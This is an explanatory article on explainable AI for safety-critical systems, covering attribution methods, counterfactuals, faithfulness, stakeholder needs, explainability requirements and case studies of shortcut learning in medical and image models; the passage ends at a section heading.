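# Explainable AI for safety-critical systems: what explanations are for and how they are stress-tested

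## What counts as an explanation in a safety-critical system?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) develops methods for showing people why an AI model produced a particular output or how the model behaves in general. An explanation in this sense is information for a person, which may be a coloured overlay on a chest X-ray, a list of sensor readings with a number beside each, a statement that the decision would have been different had one reading been lower, or a paragraph of prose. Engineers, operators, accident investigators and regulators all ask for such information where a wrong output can injure someone. Much of the dispute about it concerns whether it accurately reflects the model and what a person can safely infer from it.

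A safety-critical system is one whose failure can cause death, injury or serious damage, such as flight controls, a car's braking software or a chemical plant's shutdown system. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) covers a wider class of "critical" systems, those that directly affect human well-being, life or liberty. This class includes software that advises on prison sentences as well as automated cars.

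Makers of conventional safety-critical software start from a written specification of what the system must do. They refine each safety requirement into a design and then into code, test the parts, and test again as they join them. A reviewer can pick one requirement, such as that a press must stop when someone opens its guard, and trace it to the lines of code that carry it out.

A machine-learning model is built differently. Engineers collect examples, let an algorithm adjust the model's internal numbers until the outputs fit the examples, measure the errors, and repeat until they are satisfied with the performance. They use machine learning for a task like detecting pedestrians largely because nobody can write down the conditions under which a patch of pixels counts as one. A reviewer checking the requirement "detect pedestrians" therefore has no line of code to compare it with. McDermid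 and colleagues judged in 2021 that existing standards gave no basis for assuring systems built this way.

Test results show how often a model erred on the test examples, but not which features of the input led to the errors. They also do not cover the untested inputs that a learned model is useful for handling. Reading the model's internals helps little. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, trained a small network to predict law students' grades from three inputs, and even that had 941 adjustable weights. A model's internal structure also need not follow the features a person would use, so someone who could inspect every weight might still be unable to interpret the model.

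Explanation methods provide some of the insight that a specification would otherwise have given. They describe what influenced a model's output but do not show that the influence was justified. For example, a heat map can show that a shadow at the edge of a scan raised the score for a tumour. Whether the shadow should have raised the score is a medical question, and the people who chose the training data and accepted the trained model must answer it.

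### Local and global, added and built in

A local explanation covers one output for one input, such as why the car braked at this junction. A global explanation covers the model as a whole, such as which kinds of object it tends to miss. Neither can replace the other. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that a feature may matter a great deal to a model overall but hardly at all near one particular input, or the other way round.

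Explanations also differ in where they come from. A post-hoc explanation is computed afterwards for a model that is too complex to read. The method is model-agnostic if it only needs to run the model and record the outputs, and model-specific if it relies on the internals of one type of model. An inherently interpretable model, such as a short decision tree, is simple enough for its own structure to serve as the explanation. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

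A model's simplicity depends on its size as well as its type. A linear model has a transparent form, but a person cannot take in one with thousands of features. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) add in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs to be checked. Language-processing researchers had treated attention weights, the numbers a network uses to blend information from different words, as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on whether they reflect how the network reaches its output. The same caution applies even to people who prefer interpretable models on principle, such as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin.

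### An obstacle alarm

A very small model makes the main kinds of explanation easy to compare. An obstacle alarm has two inputs. Radar, R, is 1 if the radar detects something and 0 otherwise; camera, C, works the same way. The alarm computes the score

0.1 + 0.2R + 0.3C + 0.4RC

and sounds if the score reaches 0.5. The last term counts only when both sensors detect something, so agreement between them adds more than either brings alone.

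| Radar | Camera | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | silent |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | silent |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | silent |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | sounds |

This model is useful here because it is inherently interpretable. Anyone can check an explanation of the alarm against the formula, which is impossible for a neural network that processes camera images with many millions of weights. The case to explain is the bottom row, where both sensors are on and the alarm sounds.

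### Attributions: gradients, local fits and Shapley values

An attribution gives each input feature a number for its share in one output. Drawn over an image, it is a saliency map.

Gradient saliency obtains the numbers from calculus. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from the score S that an image network computes for one class, such as "dog". The score depends on the pixels in a complicated way, but close to a given image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

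S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w is the derivative of S with respect to the image, at I₀.

Each element of w corresponds to one pixel in one colour channel, and its size is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel's value in that channel changed slightly. The brightness of each pixel in the map shows the largest absolute value across its colour channels. Calculating the map needs only one backward pass through the network. Taking absolute values discards the sign, so a bright pixel may count for or against the class. Simonyan and colleagues warned that a map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object.

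Pixel-level maps tend to be noisy. Grad-CAM, a common alternative described in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), works on a late layer of the network, where each channel responds to some larger pattern. It averages the gradient over each channel to get its weight, adds up the weighted channels, and keeps only the positive part. The result is a coarse heat map that can be stretched over the original picture.

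For the alarm, if R and C could vary continuously, the gradient at (1,1) would be 0.2 + 0.4C = 0.6 for radar and 0.3 + 0.4R = 0.7 for the camera. These are rates of change at that point rather than portions of the output, and they sum to 1.3, which is more than the entire score.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is the method of Ribeiro and colleagues. It replaces calculus with experiment. To explain one image, the program divides it into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The coefficients of the simple model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

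L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), with L = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here f is the model under study, z is an altered copy, and z′ lists the patches left intact in that copy. Ω is a penalty on complexity, in practice a cap on how many patches may appear. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x,z)²/σ²) falls as the distance D between the copy and the original x grows, and σ sets how fast it falls.

That last setting is a choice, and it changes the coefficients in the alarm example. If all four possible copies count equally, the best linear fit is 0.4R + 0.5C, which gives 0.9 when both sensors are on, while the true score is 1.0. If each switched-off sensor halves a copy's weight, the coefficients become roughly 0.47 and 0.57. As the weight of the copy with both sensors off approaches zero, they approach the gradient's values, 0.6 and 0.7.

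Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that LIME has limits. No set of patches can explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because the tint is in every patch. If a model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear fit will be faithful, though LIME can measure and report how good the fit is. LIME was also slow. In 2016 it took about ten minutes to explain one output of a large image network. An engineer can tolerate that wait, but it is too long for the explanation to help a driver.

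Shapley values come from a 1953 result in game theory about dividing the proceeds of joint work. The features take the place of the workers. One adds them one at a time, notes how much the score rises when feature i joins, and averages that rise over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S of features other than i, n is the number of features, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. The factorial term is the probability that the features in S, and no others, come before i in a random order.

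A model usually cannot run with an input missing, so the formula needs a convention for absence. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) defines the simplest one, Baseline Shapley, in which an absent feature takes its value from a fixed reference input called the baseline. For the alarm with baseline (0,0), adding radar first raises the score from 0.1 to 0.3, a gain of 0.2, and adding the camera then raises it by 0.7. In the other order, the camera adds 0.3 and radar adds 0.6. Radar's average is (0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.4 and the camera's is (0.7 + 0.3)/2 = 0.5. These averages sum to 0.9, the difference between the baseline score of 0.1 and the actual score of 1.0.

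With the baseline (0,1), the camera already detects something and the starting score is 0.4. Adding radar always raises the score by 0.6, and adding the camera changes nothing because its value stays the same. The attributions are therefore 0.6 for radar and 0 for the camera.

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) is the version Lundberg and Lee popularized. They showed that several existing methods, including LIME, share one form, a constant plus one number per feature. They then proved that, within that form, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the numbers add up to the output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. Calculating these values exactly requires running the model for every subset of features, and each added feature doubles the number of subsets. Their Kernel SHAP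 therefore fits a linear model to a sample of subsets, much as LIME does. It weights the subsets so that fitting all of them would give the exact Shapley values. In the alarm example, those weights force the fit through 0.1 and 1.0, and the two features again get 0.4 and 0.5.

Sundararajan and Najmi point out that SHAP's uniqueness proof applies only once someone has defined what it means for a feature to be absent, and that different definitions give very different results. This weakens the case for treating SHAP's output as the correct attribution, which users sometimes base on the proof. The all-zeros baseline is a common default, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that it can produce strange attributions, since zero may have no meaning for a feature. With an average baseline, a patient of exactly average height gets an attribution of zero for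 height, however heavily the model relies on it.

One can instead average over many reference inputs, but the average can hide a feature's influence. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) explained a forecast of hourly bicycle rentals this way, and the hour of the day received an average attribution close to zero. Yet the hour had the largest attribution of any feature in more than 60 per cent of the individual comparisons. Its effect was positive against some references and negative against others, so the effects cancelled out in the average. Merrick and Taly conclude that whoever wants the explanation should choose the references deliberately, as part of the question. For example, to learn why an essay got a B+, one would compare it with essays that got an A−, not with every essay.

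### Counterfactuals and stated reasons

A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have changed the output. The standard example, from Wachter and colleagues, is a refused loan: the applicant earned £30,000 and would have got the loan with £45,000. To find such a change, a program holds the model fixed and searches for a new input x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

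where y′ is the desired output and d is the distance from the actual input x. The program raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′. For d, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all features, each divided by that feature's typical spread in the data. This distance favours answers that alter few features. Applied to a network that scored diabetes risk, the search returned statements such as that one woman's score would have been 0.51 had her serum insulin been 154.3.

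A single decision can have many counterfactuals, and Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several. However, a feature absent from a counterfactual may still have influenced the decision. The search for counterfactuals can also produce an input that could never occur. In the grades example, it assigned fractional and negative values to a variable that could only be 0 or 1, until the researchers constrained it.

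The alarm has two equally small counterfactuals. Switching off the radar lowers the score to 0.4, and switching off the camera lowers it to 0.3. Either change silences the alarm.

Stated reasons are a language-based model's account, in words, of its own decision. They include its chain of thought, the intermediate text that some models generate before the answer. No formula ties this text to the decision. In one design, developers train a separate component on explanations that people wrote. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that this training favours text that convinces people and does not guarantee that the text reflects how the model decided. A large language model generates both the decision and the account of it, but the account can still mention a consideration that had no effect on the answer and omit one that did.

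### Several correct answers about one alarm

The alarm now has three explanations that look incompatible, all of them free of error.

| Question | Radar | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| How does the rise from 0.1, with nothing detected, to 1.0 divide between the sensors? | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| With the camera already on, what accounts for the rise from 0.4 to 1.0? | 0.6 | 0 |
| Which single change would have silenced the alarm? | switching it off | switching it off |

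*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) works through a similar two-input product and reaches the same conclusion, that each attribution is valid relative to its baseline and that changing the baseline changes the question being answered. An attribution without a stated baseline is therefore incomplete, as a height is without a reference level.

An explanation that answers one question can mislead an engineer who uses it to answer another. An engineer who saw only the second row might conclude that the camera contributes nothing and remove it. The score could then never exceed 0.3, and the alarm would never sound. An engineer could make a subtler mistake with the first row. Adding radar's 0.4 to the starting score of 0.1 gives 0.5, which suggests that radar alone would reach the threshold, but the actual score with radar alone is 0.3. Shapley values divide up an effect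 that the two sensors produce jointly, so they do not predict what either would do by itself. To find that out, an engineer needs the counterfactual or a run of the model.

### Faithful, plausible, stable

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually computed. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a study of models that explain their answers about images in words, quotes a definition that distinguishes faithfulness from giving a good argument for the right answer. The distinction matters most when the model is wrong. If a scanner's software calls a healthy lung diseased because of a hospital's label in the corner of the image, a faithful explanation should cite the label and so show that the diagnosis was made for a bad reason.

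Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation looks right to a person. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it as being convincing, regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation is faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between plausibility and faithfulness in language models' explanations on two tasks, with another language model judging plausibility, but it urges caution because the sample was small. Even if the correlation holds, an individual plausible explanation may be unfaithful.

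A toy example by Merrick and Taly shows that these properties do not always occur together. A removals firm uses a model that recommends every male applicant and no one else. The model also receives data on whether the applicant is a good lifter but does not use it. For a man who lifts well, SHAP in its original definition assigns 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting. Lifting gets credit because this definition handles an absent feature by averaging the scores of applicants who share the features that are present. In the data every good lifter is a man, so knowing that someone lifts well raises the expected score from 0.9 to 1.0, just as knowing his sex does. The numbers are right as an account of what the data would lead one to expect, but false as an account of the model. They also look reassuring, since lifting is a sensible ground for hiring a mover. Kernel SHAP, which breaks the link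 between the two features, assigns 0.10 to being male and 0 to lifting.

The same arithmetic applies to an alarm that uses only its radar. If the camera never detected anything the radar missed in the recorded data, the original definition would give the unused camera half the credit, and a reviewer would wrongly believe that the camera adds protection.

An unfaithful explanation can be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting did not show how the model reached its outputs. Better user decisions therefore don't prove that an explanation is faithful, and neither does expert approval. Tests of faithfulness have to alter the input or the model and measure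 the effect. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to pass such tests in every case, because an explanation shorter than the model must lose information. They ask instead how faithful a method is for a given model, task and range of inputs.

Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when the input changes in ways that should not matter, such as slight sensor noise. Sarpong and Commey give a strict mathematical form: for some constant L, and for any two inputs x₁ and x₂,

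‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖ ≤ L ‖x₁ − x₂‖

so the attributions φ may differ by no more than L times the difference between the inputs. Raw gradient saliency, they note, fails this in practice. A high degree of stability is easy to get by itself, since a method that returned the same heat map for every image would satisfy the inequality with L = 0. Instability is more informative, though it too needs interpretation. Where two nearly identical inputs get nearly identical outputs and very different explanations, the explanation method is the natural suspect. Where the output jumps as well, the fault may be in the model, and a faithful explanation ought to jump with it.

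## Who needs an explanation, and for what purpose?

How faithful an explanation must be and how soon it must arrive depend on what it is for. McDermid and colleagues therefore grouped the people who ask for explanations by their relation to the system, then listed what they want explanations for.

McDermid and colleagues list eight classes of stakeholder. Prediction-recipients, such as hospital patients, are affected by a system's output but do not operate the system. End users, such as car drivers, operate it and are also affected by its output. Expert users, such as clinicians and remote pilots, operate it on someone else's behalf and may be held accountable for the result. Service providers put a system forward for approval and vouch for it afterwards. Regulators approve it and oversee its continued use. Accident investigators work out what went wrong, lawyers and courts settle liability,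 and insurers, who carry the financial risk, may demand stricter standards than the regulator does. Developers have no separate class because the list concentrates on people outside the development team.

Drawing on their experience with developers, industry and regulators, McDermid and colleagues identify six purposes for explanations: clarity, compliance, confidence, consent and control, challenge, and continual improvement. Clarity is a basic grasp of the model or its output, and the other five depend on it. Compliance concerns whether the system meets the law, regulations and good practice. Confidence means knowing whether to act on an output. Consent and control means being able to accept a recommendation knowingly, or to take over when an automated car hands back the driving. Challenge means contesting a decision, and continual improvement means correcting the system over its life.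 McDermid and colleagues call for empirical work to confirm how these purposes relate to stakeholders.

The kind of explanation needed depends largely on who needs it and why. A regulator deciding whether to approve a system needs a global explanation before deployment, because there is no particular output to ask about. A remote pilot deciding whether to follow a recommendation needs a local explanation in time to decide. Someone contesting a decision also needs a local explanation, usually afterwards. An investigator needs both kinds, because an account of one accident does not show whether the model would cause another. The same purpose can require different explanations for different people. For compliance, a regulator wants a global explanation in advance, while a person affected by a decision may have a legal claim to a local one afterwards.

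Some methods are also too slow for their users, as LIME was for drivers with its ten-minute wait. McDermid and colleagues needed one to two minutes on a modest computer to produce the feature-importance charts in their main example, a delay that is often acceptable on a hospital ward. They doubt that explanations during a drive would help drivers. They suggest that choosing a more powerful model for a car may be justifiable, provided that investigators can still explain its outputs after an incident.

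### Four readers of one recommendation

Their main example is a model that advises when to take an intensive-care patient off a mechanical ventilator, a step called weaning. They compared two neural networks that predict whether a patient will be ready in the next hour. They trained both on the records of 1,839 admissions and tested them on another 231. The convolutional network, which applies small filters across its input, was right 86.5 per cent of the time, and the other deep network was right 87.1 per cent of the time.

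A developer choosing between the two networks needs a global explanation, since their accuracy figures hardly differ. McDermid and colleagues used DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares the activity inside a network with its activity on a reference input. The convolutional network relied very little on ethnicity, gender or age. It relied more than the other network on the depth of the patient's breaths and the ventilator's mode, which clinicians would normally consider. The other network relied more on age and gender.

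These charts help a developer or regulator ask better questions, but they don't settle which network to use. McDermid and colleagues caution that a model that formally ignores ethnicity or gender can still be biased. Their other reason for favouring the convolutional network is that it agrees with clinical knowledge. That agreement makes the charts plausible, but they report no separate test of whether the charts were faithful to the networks. Developers also need to look beyond averages. The safety guidance *Interpretability requirements*, by Rhys Ward of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, says that developers mostly need global explanations, to predict when a model will misbehave, but also some local ones for unusual cases.

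The clinician has about an hour to decide about one patient. A chart of which inputs most affect the network's output across patients does not show which of this patient's readings raised the score, or which change would have reversed the recommendation. The clinician may also have information that the model lacks. If the patient looks exhausted but the model's output favors weaning, a counterfactual can help the clinician find the source of the disagreement.

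Clinicians may want a way to check a model's predictions rather than an account of how it works. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, followed a team for 18 months as it developed software to predict the risk of cerebral palsy from three-minute videos of infants. The team's explanation methods did not satisfy the hospital's clinicians, but a simple graph of the predictions did, because they could check it against their own assessment of the child. The study involved three clinicians and nine infants, and the team showed each prediction only after the clinicians had decided on treatment. It therefore gives evidence of what clinicians found acceptable, but only experiments with operators can show whether an explanation improves their decisions.

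The patient, or a relative if the patient is sedated, has to decide whether to agree. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) write in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* that explanations should help patients assess risk, put it in context and know what to do next. A ranked list of ventilator readings helps little with these tasks. The patient needs to know the danger of coming off the ventilator too early and of staying on it too long, how often the model errs, whether the clinician agrees with it, and how to object. Most of this information comes from test results and the clinician, and is not in any attribution.

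If the patient is harmed after coming off the ventilator, an investigator needs to know what data the model received, what it advised, what the clinician saw, and whether a different reading would have changed the output. The investigator must also find out whether other patients face the same danger, which requires a global explanation, and why the hospital and the developers thought the model was fit for use.

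### Describing and justifying

Explanation methods cannot answer that last question, since they describe a feature's influence without justifying it. McDermid and colleagues trace this limit to training, where a feature gains influence by helping the model produce accurate results. Whether that influence is justified therefore depends on whether the developers chose suitable data, the right measure of performance and an acceptable balance of errors, and only people can give the reasons for those choices.

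For example, an automated car might brake hard for a life-size picture of a person on the side of a bus. A faithful saliency map would highlight the picture but would not show that the developers had accepted frequent false alarms so that the car would miss fewer real pedestrians. An injured passenger who asks why the car braked is owed that reason, and might dispute it.

Gilpin and colleagues discuss an apparent counterexample, in which a cancer classifier is given scans that carry the hospital's label. If a saliency map highlights the label, people can see that something is wrong without interviewing the developers, so the attribution alone appears to expose the fault.

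To do so, it relies on every reader's assumption that a hospital's name is not a sign of cancer, which is easy to overlook because nobody disputes it. The corresponding assumption for the ventilator model is open to dispute. Age might be a sound guide to whether a patient can breathe unaided, or it might be a proxy for past habits of treating older patients differently. The attribution for age could be the same in both cases.

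The counterexample does show that a faithful attribution can be enough to reject a model, although no attribution is enough to accept one. Nothing the developers could say would make a hospital's name an acceptable basis for a diagnosis. Before rejecting the model, an engineer should still cover the name on the scan and run the model again, in case the map is wrong. A map centred on the tumour doesn't justify accepting the model, because the model may still misjudge tumours or have been trained on the wrong population.

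To repair the model, the engineer has to find out how it came to rely on the label. Perhaps one hospital treated the most serious cases and so supplied most of the scans that showed cancer. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, distinguish explaining which inputs a model used from explaining how training led it to use them. They point out that if a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, the people in charge need the training history too, because it may suggest where else the system will make the same mistake.

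Some methods recover part of this history by finding the training examples that most influenced an output. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and found that only 2 per cent dealt with tracing outputs to training data. McDermid and colleagues' argument would still hold even with a complete trace, because the trace could identify the misleading scans but not show why someone judged them suitable.

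### One word for several things

Gilpin and colleagues complain that researchers switch between the technical and everyday senses of "explanation" without noticing. As a result, their software produces explanations in the technical sense that don't serve the intended purpose. In one example, a self-driving car hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian, and an explanation that answers one party's question doesn't help the others. The developer wants to know how the car interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to know that it was trying to save a life, and a court wants to know which rules led to the damage and who is responsible.

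Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) note in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* that the rule-based expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s could print every step of their reasoning, but developers often found the printouts hard to interpret and users found them largely unintelligible. Preece and colleagues suggest combining three layers of explanation, so that each reader can open the one they need: a trace of the model's internal states, a representation of how inputs relate to the output, and evidence that the system behaves properly in general.

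People are also confused about what is being explained. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) separates explaining a model's prediction from explaining the thing in the world that the model predicts. "Why did the model call this patient ready?" and "Why is this patient ready?" sound alike at a bedside, but a clinician who takes an answer to the first as an answer to the second may treat a statistical association as a medical cause. The word "justification" is also used inconsistently. McDermid and colleagues use it for good reasons for a decision, while Sheh and Monteath apply it to any explanation of a specific decision.

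Gilpin and colleagues propose judging each explanation by its role, its audience and what the system can explain. They want each explanation to have a label, like the nutrition label on food, that rates its accuracy, detail, faithfulness and intelligibility. Their table of ideal properties is open to objection because it lists high faithfulness for explanations given to developers and regulators, but only low faithfulness for those given to people affected by a decision, which are meant to build confidence. They also warn against systems that win trust without deserving it, and a patient who agreed to weaning because of a reassuring but unfaithful explanation would be trusting such a system. An explanation for a patient can leave out most of the detail, but what remains must still be true of the model if the patient's consent depends on it.

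Vague aims remain common in research. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) argues that the field's technical focus often leads it to neglect what stakeholders want. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' sample, 77 per cent of the papers proposed a new method, 11 per cent formally defined an explainability objective and 11 per cent included a user study. A language model read the papers, and in a check on 25 questions its answers matched the researchers' 88 per cent of the time. The researchers also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods. Fifteen did not know how to check an explanation's quality, though 26 said that the methods had helped at least moderately. People who found the methods useful may have been more willing to answer, and without a way to check quality it is hard to know how much the methods helped.

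### From a word to a requirement

Software engineers have tried to solve the problem by including explainability in a system's requirements. Sporsem and colleagues quote a template that Köhl and colleagues proposed in 2019, in which a system must be explainable to a target group, in a context, with respect to a particular aspect of the thing to be explained. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) uses nearly the same template as a general requirement, with more specific requirements under it. For the ventilator, the requirement might be that the system must be explainable to intensive-care clinicians, at the bedside before weaning, with respect to the readings that most raised the patient's score.

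This is a clear improvement on "the system shall be explainable", but a tester still could not tell whether a given display meets it. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, list ten properties of a well-written explainability requirement, including that it covers only one thing and that an objective test can verify it. Their studies used small samples and drew on reviews of consumer apps, so the list has not yet been shown to work for safety-critical systems. They left out correctness, although practitioners rated it highly, because nobody can tell from the wording alone whether a requirement specifies what the reader needs, so a precise, testable requirement can still specify the wrong explanation.

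A testable requirement for the ventilator might be that the display names three readings within ten seconds. It might also require that, in at least 95 per cent of test cases, resetting those three to agreed reference values lowers the score more than resetting three others picked at random. These figures are illustrative. The test would measure speed and one aspect of faithfulness, but not whether clinicians make better weaning decisions with the display. That would need a separate requirement and a trial with clinicians.

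Practitioners find it hard to write explainability requirements. Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, asked eight practitioners at the vehicle maker Daimler Truck to draft and check such requirements for a side-guard assistance feature that regulations make mandatory. The participants did not share an understanding of what an explanation was. Their discussions drifted towards more familiar properties such as performance and safety, and they were unsure how to make the explainability requirements measurable. When checking the requirements, they often discussed the wording rather than whether the explanations would help anyone. These findings are preliminary and come from one company, but they suggest that standard techniques for writing requirements will not settle what explanations are for if the engineers have not agreed on it. Regulators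 that set their own explainability objectives, such as the European aviation agency EASA, face the same difficulty.

### Matching tests to purposes

Each purpose can fail in a different way, so a test has to look for the failure that matters to the reader in question.

| Purpose | Main reader | Timing | What failure looks like | Test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Everyone | Before, during or after a decision | The explanation looks right but does not reflect what the model computed | Alter the features it names, or the model itself, and measure the effect |
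| Compliance | Regulator, service provider, court | Before approval; afterwards for an individual decision | An acceptable explanation hides reliance on a forbidden or dangerous feature | Try to change the explanation while keeping the model's decisions the same |
| Confidence | Expert user; regulator before approval | During the decision; before deployment | The user accepts wrong advice or rejects right advice | Give users a mix of correct and incorrect outputs, with and without explanations, and compare their decisions |
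| Consent and control | Patient, driver, remote pilot | During the decision, with time left to act | The person agrees without grasping the risk, or takes over too late | Run a realistic trial under time pressure, including unfamiliar conditions |
| Challenge | Patient, lawyer, court | Once the decision is known | The explanation omits a factor that changed the outcome, or blames one that did not | Rerun the recorded case with the disputed factor changed |
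| Continual improvement | Developer, accident investigator | Before deployment and after incidents | Engineers correct what the explanation points to, and the fault remains | Plant a known fault and see whether engineers find it with the explanation |

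## Do explanations help engineers find faults before deployment?

The best-known faults that engineers have found by using explanations are shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no connection to the task. A model that relies on one can score well in tests and then fail wherever the feature is missing or means something else. Researchers also call this reliance Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when he saw no face. Ordinary tests often miss shortcuts because the test data comes from the same source as the training data and contains the same feature.

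### Asthma, horses and chest X-rays

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, they gave a random patient who died a higher risk than a random survivor 86% of the time (an AUC of 0.86), compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs.

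A less accurate method produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the team asked the doctors about this rule at the next project meeting, and the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide admissions could send asthmatics home, even though their lower death rate depended on hospital treatment.

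The readable rules revealed this fault without any earlier evidence of it, but they belonged to a different model from the neural networks the team hoped to use. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the team inferred the networks must also have learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk. Engineers could have repaired that one fault, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, but the team rejected the networks because it couldn't tell what else needed repair. For example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk too, if pregnant women had also received more aggressive care. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but anyone could correct it by changing a weight by hand.

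For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of the patients with a more accurate model that was still inherently interpretable:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a graph of how one input raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of inputs. The function g converts the probability of death into log odds, a scale on which the contributions add up. The model's AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. Its graph for asthma showed the old pattern of lower risk. Its graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed lower risk, which the original project's researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause and recommended further investigation. An odd graph for heart rate led them to discover that the data had no rates between 40 and 120, apparently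 because every normal rate had been entered as zero.

The pneumonia model has 56 graphs, few enough for a doctor to look through. A second model, for hospital readmissions, had more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues showed only the six most important terms for each of three patients. In a model that large, a fault can go unnoticed because nobody looks at the graph that contains it, even if every graph is readable.

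Engineers have also found shortcuts in models too complex to read. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers, an older statistical type and a deep network, on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well in tests. The researchers explained the classifiers' outputs with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through a model, dividing it at each step until every pixel has a share. The resulting heat maps for the network centred on the horse and rider, while those for the older classifier centred on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a tag naming their source.

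Nobody had noticed the tag, so in this case too the suspicion came from the explanation. The researchers confirmed the suspicion by editing images. Removing the tag made the older classifier much less confident that the image showed a horse, and pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the output from "car" to "horse".

The same team missed another shortcut when inspecting heat maps by hand, one at a time, although the maps contained evidence of it. The deep network was recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding that software adds to make pictures square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues found this only after they had a program compute the heat maps for every image in a class and sort similar maps into groups. A person then needs to look at a few groups rather than thousands of images. The aeroplane maps fell into clearly separate groups,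 one of which highlighted the padded borders, and changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

Many teams had trained COVID-19 detectors on chest X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another, so the detectors could use any systematic difference between the sources as a shortcut. To find out whether they did, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a detector the same way, with 408 positive images collected from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. When they tested it on X-rays from Spanish hospitals, it lost half of its predictive performance. Simpler models also lost performance, and so did the detector when the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease. This left shortcuts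 as the best explanation for the drop.

DeGrave and colleagues then used saliency maps to identify the shortcuts. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted image edges, arrows, and the markers that radiographers use to show left and right. To test the markers, they swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved in the expected direction, and by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

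External testing had already shown that something was wrong, and the explanations helped to identify the problem. Explanations can also help when external tests are misleading. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from both sources. If more men than women were infected at both, a detector could use sex to predict infection and still do well at a new hospital.

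Engineers can also look for shortcuts in the data without explaining any model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each detect one kind of shortcut. If such a classifier can separate the positive images in a dataset from the negative ones, the shortcut is available to any model trained on that dataset. The method found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, a public dataset, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Engineers can run this check before training a diagnostic model, but it covers only shortcuts that someone has built a classifier to detect.

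### Tests with planted faults

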